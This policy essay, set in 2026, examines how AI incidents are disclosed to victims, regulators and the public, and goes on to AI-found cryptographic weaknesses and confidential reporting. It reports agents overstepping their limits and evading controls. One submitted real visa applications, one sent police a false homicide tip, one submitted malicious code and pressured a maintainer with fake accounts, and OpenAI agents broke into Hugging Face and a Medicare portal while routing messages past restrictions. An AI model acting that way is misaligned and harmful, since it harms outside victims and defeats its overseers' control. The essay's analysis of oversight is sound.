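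On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed two incidents in an account of unintended actions by its models on live websites. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes both. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. In July, another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected the tip in late September, told the police in early October, and published its account within days.

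The police complained that detecting and reporting the tip had taken about two months, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. The deadlines in the AI laws start only when a developer knows of an incident or has reason to suspect one, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time, and even a strict deadline would hardly have helped in this case.

### A test run by a government

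In July, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and safeguards against cyberattacks off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In October, the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic published its own assessment that month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

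The incident was probably public before then, because GovAI's 18 September brief mentions an AI agent that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It is unknown when the institute noticed the attack or when it told the maintainer. The date the maintainer was told matters more, because a maintainer who accepts malicious code can pass it on to everyone who uses the project.

### How long it took

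The numbers in brackets are days since the incident began. They are ranges where only the month of the incident is known.

| Incident | Began | Developer or tester knew | Victim told | Regulator or cyber agency told | Public told | What prompted publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9) | 20 July (9), but had detected the attack itself | EU AI Office: date unknown | 16 July (5) by Hugging Face; 21 July (10) by OpenAI | The victim |
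| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August (54) | 10 September (83) | 15 September (88), by the victim | 23 September (96) | An official |
| Google and three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 19 September (110–141) | A journalist |
| Anthropic and visa forms | May | Unknown | Date unknown | Date unknown | 9 October (131–161) | The company |
| Anthropic and Philadelphia police | July | Late September (roughly 50–90) | Early October (roughly 60–100) | Unknown | 9 October (70–100) | The company |
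| UK institute and software project | July | Unknown | Unknown | A government body ran the test | Probably by 18 September (at most 79) | Apparently the institute |

These cases can't show how long developers usually take to disclose incidents, because they include only incidents that became public, and some developers may have kept others to themselves. But they do show that when one party is informed, there is no guarantee that others are. Hugging Face and the public knew about an attack before the developer did. The three companies whose systems Gemini entered may have heard within days or not until September. In Australia, the victim told the cyber defence agency because OpenAI had not.

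### OpenAI's reason for waiting

OpenAI said it had delayed telling Australia because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a full account. This reason has some merit, since the company was searching through billions of test and training runs, and a hasty warning might have named the wrong system or alarmed people needlessly about patients' records. But in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better. Smalley and Greig quote its admission that "we should have shared preliminary findings sooner". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated to Australian lawmakers on 6 October that the company had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

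OpenAI had already published an unfinished account of the Hugging Face attack. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened. A week later it added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, and said it would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. The evidence was no more complete in July than in August. OpenAI more likely handled the two incidents differently because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, while nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach.

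OpenAI's notice to Australia was also inaccurate, despite the delay. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, the company said the model had retrieved "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics", according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). Unless OpenAI meant different things by "credentials", the late warning falsely reassured Services Australia about which passwords and keys to change.

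Meanwhile, the flaw seems to have stayed open. Services Australia confirmed it on 15 September, about 12 weeks after an AI agent found it and almost five weeks after OpenAI learned of it. A human attacker could have used it at any point in those weeks. An email in August giving only the system's address and the date of the break-in would have let the agency start repairs.

### Did anyone have to report the Hugging Face attack?

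GovAI notes that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. This is probably because loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack hurt nobody. The attack might have counted as deceiving the developer to get around controls, since the agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and passed messages to each other through a system meant for something else. But that would also have required evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta conclude that no such breakout has clearly met the threshold.

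The EU's position was less clear. Fischer and Presta explain that the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The attack arguably caused none of these. The European Commission says serious cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance is not binding. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

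OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office anyway. The Office judged the report insufficient and, by mid-October, had reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. These early inquiries seem to be what Fischer and Presta mean when they write that the Office had "opened an investigation". On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Office's response shows one advantage of requiring companies to report to an agency with technical staff, which can ask for more when a company's first account is inadequate.

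California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Yet according to the state's own officials, OpenAI had not been required to report the attack to the state.

### How American officials reacted

American officials relied heavily on what others had published. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August that its failure to ensure its products were safe posed an imminent risk of substantial harm to their states. Their description of the Hugging Face test was "based on public reporting". A 9 September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited outside researchers' discoveries about the German wiki, including signs that the agents had tried to impersonate its administrators.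 If OpenAI and Hugging Face had told only a confidential recipient, these officials might have had nothing to act on.

The White House responded after Anthropic's October disclosure through its new Super Intelligence Force, which said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to the federal government. The next day CISA, the National Security Agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

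Hoefer sets out the definition of a "super intelligence control incident" in that guidance. One occurs when an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the rules or security measures its operator put in place to limit the task or keep humans in charge. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Actions that an attacker induces, for example by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads, do not count as the primary cause. A separate definition covers near misses.

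This fits the events of 2026 better than the state laws' focus on injury. It would probably cover the Hugging Face attack and the visa applications, and perhaps the takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July, before its agents broke into Hugging Face. It is less clear whether it would cover Gemini's break-ins, because Google could argue that the model was following its instructions to hack and that the people who set up the test had made the mistake. The three companies would have needed a warning either way.

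### Telling the victim is a separate duty

The owner of an attacked system needs less information than a regulator, but needs it sooner. Services Australia had a flaw to close, the companies that Gemini entered had passwords to change, and the Philadelphia police had a false lead to discard. None of them had to know why the model behaved as it did or what this implied about future models, which can take a developer weeks to work out. A victim can start work once it knows the time of the break-in, the system involved and provisionally what the agent touched, as long as the developer says which details may change.

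Much of the case for secrecy also doesn't apply to victims. A victim already owns the flawed system, so learning how an agent got in gives it no new way to attack others unless other systems have the same flaw. If they do, as with the flaw in JFrog's tool, the developer can report the technical details to the software's maker under embargo and still tell the victim that a break-in happened.

The AI laws set deadlines only for telling governments, which is not a reliable substitute for telling the victim. Australia found this even though the victim was part of its government. The email reached Services Australia on 10 September, but other parts of the government that needed to respond did not hear for another nine days. A duty to send a notice is not enough either, because an email to an inbox that staff check once a day would satisfy it. A useful rule would require the developer to keep trying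 until a person responsible for the system confirms receiving the notice.

A duty to warn victims that applied only to developers would leave gaps, because outsiders run some of the tests. Irregular was testing Gemini when the model entered the three companies' sites, and a government institute was running Mythos 5 when the model attacked the software project. The organisation running the model is usually the first to have records of what it did, so it is best placed to warn the victim. The developer could be responsible for checking that the victim has been warned, since it may be the only one able to tell whether the same model has done the same thing elsewhere.

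Once a victim knows, it may tell the public. A developer might dislike that, but Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI's staff. When they found the stolen credentials four days later, they could connect them to a known attack within hours. OpenAI then searched its older records and found the Medicare breach. OpenAI's own alert on 19 July might eventually have led it to that breach, but without the announcement it would have had less reason to hurry.

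## Who should know when AI finds weaknesses in the internet's encryption?

An encryption method has no single owner to warn, unlike the Medicare portal that OpenAI's agent broke into. Banks, browsers, phones and armies rely on the same few methods, each of which depends on a mathematical problem that people believe nobody can solve in a useful amount of time. If someone finds a quicker solution, programmers can't repair the method, so everyone has to switch to another, which can take years. Even after the switch, an attacker who has recorded old messages may be able to read them.

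In 2026, Anthropic published the full details of one encryption weakness found by AI and reported a second privately to the US government. OpenAI also reported a discovery of its own privately to the government. Both companies still withhold nearly all the details of what they reported.

### An attack published in full

HAWK is a *digital signature scheme*, a method of proving who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. Its designers built it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if anyone builds a powerful enough one. It was a candidate to become a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard and had survived two years of expert review.

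Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it cut the expected computation needed to work out a secret key by a factor of about 67 million, although the larger versions remained impractical to attack.

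Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of its paper to the US government and industry partners. It published the paper with demonstration code on 28 July. A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). They could decide so quickly partly because they had known about the attack for weeks.

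Full publication was easy to justify because nobody was using HAWK yet. The remedy was not to adopt it, and the published details let other cryptographers check the result. Anthropic recognised that the next case might be harder. It asked how researchers should respond if a model broke encryption that people already relied on, and said that academia, government and industry should answer that question together.

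### A warning without the details

The harder case came within months, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the statement, they did not specify whether the weaknesses were the same. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not mention consulting academics in the statement.

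*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private talks began in the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Google paused too, according to a Reuters story in Geo News (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026).

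| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | The companies and the government begin private talks |
| October | Anthropic reportedly pauses its cryptography research |
| November | Google reportedly does the same |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes separate research on the mathematics behind two newer encryption standards |
| 2 December | Three US agencies announce that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use |
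| 3 December | Newspapers report that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic led to the warning, and that the NSA had asked both to pause |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic publish their joint statement |
| 6 December | Reuters reports Google's pause and the NSA's draft rules for future research |

By 5 December the public knew that AI had helped find weaknesses in encryption now in use. The companies had said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had also said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's *post-quantum* standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The government and the companies wanted everyone to move to those standards faster.

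The companies did not disclose which algorithms were weak, how their researchers had found the weaknesses, or exactly when. Knowing the algorithms and the methods would help an attacker. The dates might help a rival work out which model made the discovery, and so how capable its own model would need to be. But without the dates, outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly".

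Anthropic and OpenAI also said they were moving up their own switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, and that critical systems would finish earlier. Without learning what the weakness is, outsiders can infer that companies that know the details consider it serious enough to justify expensive work, but not so urgent that they must finish within weeks.

### Could defenders act on the warning?

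The NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a release on 2 December that was hard to interpret. They said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" but did, alongside quantum computing, present "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Both statements can be true, since the first is about the present and the second is partly about the future. But a threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few targets, and the agencies did not rule that out.

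Anthropic's publication two days earlier made the warning more confusing. The research concerned *lattice cryptography*, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, and made the company slightly less confident in those standards over the long run. People heard that the replacement encryption was a little weaker than expected just before officials urged them to adopt it sooner. The advice still made sense, because the new attack would need a quantum computer far beyond anything that exists. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, found it unclear on 2 December whether the agencies meant this research or something else.

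NIST (2026) said the next day that it remained confident in its standards. The companies did not say explicitly that the two sets of findings were unrelated until the joint statement on 5 December. They could probably have said so on the first day without giving attackers useful help. In the meantime, Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported experts saying there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, describes headlines that gave people the impression that it soon would.

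The price of bitcoin fell sharply after the warning. Bitcoin relies on digital signatures to prove who owns each coin, so a weakness in its signature scheme could let a thief spend other people's coins. In its guidance, the NSA told operators of national security systems to remove several encryption methods that the government had never approved for those systems, including some that cryptocurrencies use. The NSA did not say that the methods were weak, so traders could read the list as a hint about the weaknesses or as routine maintenance. Withholding the algorithms' names left people guessing, on poor evidence, which ones were affected.

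Defenders could still do a good deal. The NSA told organisations to list where they use vulnerable types of encryption, identify equipment they cannot update, and adopt the current version of the protocol that secures web connections. Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up their own plans. The NSA's advice works whichever current algorithm turns out to be weak, because the remedy is always to replace it.

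The missing details matter more to an organisation that can't replace everything at once. If the weakness affects signatures, the organisation should first protect the systems that check software updates, since an attacker might forge an update. If the weakness affects the secrecy of messages, the organisation should first protect information that must stay private for many years. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so each month of delay may expose more of it. The guidance suggests longer keys for some older methods as a stopgap, but an organisation can't judge how much they help against a weakness that nobody has described.

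Official advice also differed on urgency. The NSA told those responsible for national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also wanted organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to hurry, but recommended a "measured approach" for most users. The British advice is probably better for a small business, which can do more harm by rushing a security change than by waiting for its suppliers to update their products.

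### Should the research stop?

Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when defenders need time to prepare (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she distinguishes careful publication from slowing down discovery itself. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If researchers stop trying, weak methods will stay in use, and other countries may find the weaknesses first. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in more cryptography because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

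The joint statement cites Goldwasser's argument with approval, although both companies had reportedly paused the research she wants to protect. VandeHei reports that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions about research into code-breaking, which he called a "huge national security issue."

The main argument for a pause is that nobody can steal a result that does not exist. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. This is a serious argument because the companies are largely responsible for their own security, and OpenAI's agents reached its research computers without permission in July. But the risk of theft is at least as strong a reason to improve security as to pause, and a pause would not stop a foreign laboratory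 from making the discovery itself.

That laboratory may not be far behind. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates also hold for cryptography, the pause has used up well over half of the lead. In July, researchers released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks (The Hacker News, 2026). Five AI models each broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to twelve of the full-strength schemes in a harder group. Finding a weakness in a major internet standard is much more difficult, but several models already have some of the necessary skills.

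In the 1970s, IBM's cryptographers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Few people outside governments worked on codes then, and the secret lasted about 16 years, until academics rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM team, confirmed this account in 1994. Now that AI models can search for weaknesses continuously, a government would be unwise to expect a similar secret to last even a fraction of that time.

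Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that restricting the research would fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He is right in the long run, but withholding the methods may still give defenders several months to replace weak encryption. If the search stops, they learn nothing more in those months about what else they need to replace. The case for keeping methods secret is therefore considerably stronger than the case for a general pause.

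### Other countries and other companies

The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). His confirmation gave the public a second opinion from outside the companies and the US government, though it came from a close American ally. The number of other governments briefed is not public. Hospitals and banks in other countries use the same encryption and have to trust a warning that their own officials may be unable to check.

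Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the government's call on the day it appeared, so they had presumably heard something beforehand, though most companies had not. A large cloud provider with advance notice can update its customers' connections centrally. This protects many people who don't know about the problem, but it does less for factories and utilities that run their own old equipment.

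Anthropic's new shareholders also learned about the pause late. The company's shares began trading on 19 November, and newspapers reported the NSA's request two weeks later. Whether the request was material is debatable. Cryptography research probably contributes little to Anthropic's revenue, but investors might care that an intelligence agency can halt some of the company's research without announcing it.

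The NSA's draft rules would leave out more people. They might require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and limit commercial customers' use of models to find weaknesses in algorithms. The agency is also considering a right to see significant code-breaking results first. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Many of the people best able to check a finding or design a replacement algorithm work at foreign universities or are foreign employees of American companies. It isn't yet clear whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

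### When the recipient also breaks codes

The NSA protects the government's most sensitive networks, but it also spies on foreign governments by breaking their codes. A weakness in a common encryption method threatens those networks but makes the spying easier. The agency might therefore prefer to fix its own systems quietly and use the weakness against everyone else.

The agency's behaviour in December was mostly reassuring. According to VandeHei, it issued the warning sooner than even the companies had expected. It also recommended replacing the older methods, which would eventually make the weaknesses useless for spying. But replacement takes years, and during that time an agency can sincerely want its own side to move quickly while still reading the messages of those who move slowly.

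The US government has a procedure for this conflict, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, in which agencies decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for intelligence and police work. The White House published the current charter in November 2017. It works roughly as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the vendor and the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA.
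2. Other agencies have five business days to say whether the flaw affects their work.
3. If they can't agree on what to do, a board of departments and agencies decides. It considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage an attack could do, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the government normally tells the vendor within seven business days.
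5. If the decision is to keep the flaw secret, the board reconsiders it every year.

The charter presumes that disclosure is usually in the national interest, and there is some evidence that agencies follow it. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious error in how Windows checked digital certificates, and publicly took credit for the report. The first published figures show that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had reviewed in earlier years. But it did not publish how many it kept secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it usually discloses the flaws it reviews.

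The best-known failure began before the 2017 charter. For years the NSA kept a Windows flaw secret so that it could exploit it with a tool called EternalBlue. It warned Microsoft in early 2017, but only because it had learned that someone had probably stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March, the thieves published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt British hospitals and many other organisations. The warning gave careful users two months to update, but it came too late for many others.

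Whether a flaw is safe to keep secret depends partly on how often other people find the same one. Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 secret software flaws in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. That low rate made secrecy look fairly safe, but it comes from a time when people did nearly all the searching. The repeated discoveries of the PHP flaw suggest that the estimate no longer holds for software that AI models can examine.

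It is also unclear how the process would apply to the autumn findings. The charter mainly covers flaws in particular hardware and software, which have a vendor to notify, and it allows special handling when an agreement with a private company restricts disclosure. The better protection in this case is that the government did not make the discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI know what the weaknesses are, so the NSA cannot keep them entirely to itself. Letting the government classify such findings would weaken that protection, because people who knew about a weakness could no longer warn others.

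China's government learns about flaws much sooner. Since September 2021, companies that make hardware or software have had to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Unlike the EU's rule, this applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw. The regulations also forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

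The ministry has enforced the policy. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported Log4Shell privately to the foundation that maintained the software, following the practice of coordinated disclosure. The ministry then suspended a security partnership with the company for six months because the company had not also told the ministry promptly. Chinese companies learned from this to tell the state early, even when the people able to fix the flaw already knew.

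Some evidence suggests that the reports help Chinese spies. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), written for the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso traced how the ministry passes reports to other bodies, including one connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2022) judged that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of previously unknown flaws. Microsoft inferred this from timing, and the hackers may have improved for other reasons. But the arrangement gives an intelligence agency a chance to use flaws before the products' makers have fixed them.

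Giving the NSA the right to see code-breaking results first would create a similar opportunity. The United States could reduce the danger by having companies report to a civilian body at the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google partly did this when they spoke to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. NIST writes the encryption standards and doesn't collect intelligence, so it has much less reason to leave a weak standard in use. It would need enough detail to judge the weakness for itself, and the authority to warn the public even if the NSA preferred to wait.

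## What is lost when only the regulator knows?

A civilian agency has less reason than an intelligence agency to keep a flaw secret so it can use it for spying, but a report that only the agency reads can still fail to protect anyone. The agency may be unable to act on it, or the company may have left out the worst part. But publishing every report gives companies a reason to disclose less, if they expect what they write to be used in a lawsuit.

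### A regulator that can't act

California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents but has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI. The attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless a company has broken the law, and many AI dangers are legal. LawAI adds that both offices need specialist expertise to evaluate what they receive. That expertise costs money, and Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that running CISA's mandatory cyber-incident reporting system will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger.

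Publishing the reports would not solve this by itself, because a newspaper can't halt a model. A competent agency can demand answers in private, as the EU's AI Office did when it found OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack insufficient. Giving the agency more staff and stronger powers is the better remedy. But if an agency neglects a report that nobody else has read, the legislators who set its budget won't find out that anything is wrong.

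### A company that writes its own record

The regulator usually learns only what the company chose to investigate and write down. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to identify four types of practice that can hide a risk. Well-known cases from those industries illustrate them:

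- *Information generation* is influence over what research people do and how they do it. In 1954, American tobacco companies set up a research committee that steered much of its money away from the question of whether smoking caused cancer. An AI developer could avoid testing a model for a danger it would rather not find.
- *Information visibility* is control over who sees the results, inside and outside the company. In 2012, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to failing to report safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia to the US regulator. In 2005, the chemical company DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle government claims that it had withheld evidence about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. The evidence included a 1981 finding that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby.
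- *Perceived information credibility* is how far people trust the evidence. Tobacco companies spent decades telling smokers that the link with cancer was unproven. An AI developer could dismiss a worrying outside test as unrealistic.
- *Information acknowledgment* is whether the company admits that a risk exists. In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. An AI developer could define "incident" so narrowly that its own failures don't count.

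*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) estimates that the tobacco industry's concealment lasted about fifty years and predicts that AI developers will face similar incentives. But the drug and chemical cases are closer parallels, because both companies were already legally required to report to a regulator. They left information out, and the regulator had no easy way to notice.

Independent auditors and heavier penalties for misreporting would help, as Kolt and colleagues suggest. Investigators also need records that the company cannot quietly change. According to Hoefer, under the federal guidance of October 2026 developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and analyse the root cause. But the guidance is voluntary. A company can publish a flattering account as easily as it can file one with the regulator, so publication alone does little to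 correct the record. However, somebody who knows better, such as the owner of an attacked system, may read a published account and object.

### Lessons that stay in one place

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching an airport near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to United, which warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

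AI developers had a similar but more fortunate experience in 2026. After OpenAI publicly described the Hugging Face attack, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). A confidential report to one government would probably not have prompted those searches.

Lessons can also travel privately. The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange some of them, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they were carrying out their agreement. Bommasani and colleagues suggest letting agencies pass anonymised findings to other developers. Federal arrangements for doing so are still at an early stage: NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, lists the sharing of incident information as future work. ("SI" stands for super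 intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI.)

Private sharing also leaves out people who build on AI models without belonging to any industry body. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models, running on ordinary local machines, could power a worm that changed its strategy as it spread between computers. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. No regulator has a list of everyone who uses these tools, so a lesson for those users has to be public.

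### Accounts that nobody else can check

Outsiders sometimes find what a company has missed. Merken and Scarcella report that after OpenAI's July disclosure, outside researchers identified further incidents that appeared to involve OpenAI's agents. The researchers knew what to look for partly because OpenAI and Hugging Face had published details. If only a regulator had received those details, its staff would have had to do all the searching.

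A regulator could instead bring in vetted experts sworn to secrecy. That works for checking a particular account if the experts get enough access. GovAI notes that the voluntary investigations after some of the 2026 incidents produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. These experts also cannot replace people who find a problem because they happen to run the affected website or study an unusual pattern of traffic.

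Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy. Secrecy also works against that purpose, because researchers and other governments can't use evidence that stays in the Office of Emergency Services.

### Files that leak

Hackers broke into the SEC's electronic filing system in 2016 and stole companies' unpublished financial results. According to charges the SEC brought in 2019, traders used the results to make at least $4.1 million. In January 2024, intruders entered a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that anyone had taken the files, but warned that the intruders might have had access to them.

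A store of AI incident reports would be at least as attractive to thieves. A secret leak can be worse than publication, because the thief learns of a weakness that defenders still don't know about. Bommasani and colleagues see little risk in giving governments sensitive commercial information as long as those governments can assure companies of good security. An agency can also reduce the danger by holding less information. For example, its staff could read the most sensitive logs on the developer's premises and keep only their conclusions. The developer would then have to preserve the logs so that the agency could return to them later.

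### Why publishing everything could backfire

Hoefer observes that a candid report shows what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Other developers need these facts, and so does anyone suing the company. If every report became public, a company's lawyers would have good reason to remove the engineers' doubts and describe the failure as vaguely as the law allows. Some companies might also run fewer tests.

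California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack may strengthen this incentive. The state may well be right to sue, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed that it did so four months after OpenAI voluntarily confirmed its part in the attack.

There is less direct evidence that publicity reduces reporting. Bommasani and colleagues cite signs of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. But doctors may fail to report a reaction for reasons unrelated to publicity, such as being busy. Confidentiality also does not remove the fear of punishment when the agency that reads the report can fine the company. Bommasani and colleagues think reporting works better when companies and regulators both want to reduce the risk, or when the law offers a safe harbour to those who report.

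### What confidentiality buys in aviation

The Virginia crash led to the best-known safe harbour, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA confidential reports of mistakes and hazards. NASA removes identifying details, warns the people who can fix urgent problems, and publishes reports and safety lessons from them.

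The FAA still decides whether a pilot broke a rule. But if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots who have broken the rules in the previous five years. The FAA gives up a fairly small penalty, often for a mistake it would never have discovered, and other pilots can learn from the mistake.

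This bargain depends on three other arrangements. NASA collects the reports but doesn't punish pilots, so they have less to fear from reporting honestly. It also publishes what it learns, so the public can find out about a hazard while the person who reported it stays protected. When an aircraft crashes, a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates and publishes its findings, so a confidential report never replaces a public account of a serious accident.

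AI reporting has only parts of this. NIST could play NASA's role in the United States, since it sets standards and does not fine AI companies. The EU's AI Office both receives incident reports and helps enforce the law. The California, New York and Illinois laws provide for anonymised annual reports, but none sets up an independent public investigation of a serious failure.

Another difference is that NASA receives reports from individual pilots, who can be hard to identify in a large profession, while AI laws mostly expect reports from a few large companies. A pilot who forgets to check an altitude has also acted less deliberately than a company that restarts a risky test after a warning. The aviation example therefore supports protecting engineers who report their own mistakes more than it supports giving companies broad immunity.

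### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief recommends seven changes to state and EU reporting rules:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to identify which agent, and whose, was responsible.
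5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

More reliable identification might have let Hugging Face warn OpenAI directly. EU rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons with one another, and the seventh recommendation addresses this gap.

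Near misses can reveal a weak safeguard before anyone is hurt, but developers run huge numbers of tests, and agents try to get around restrictions in many of them. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow list of reportable harms, because some earlier systems asked for too much, which made the important reports hard to find. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a near miss as an event that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident, which could cover a great many tests. The agencies leave a common severity scale to future work. Until they have one, a sensible compromise would be for developers to report in full the near misses in which an agent got past a working safeguard, and to report only the number of other near misses.

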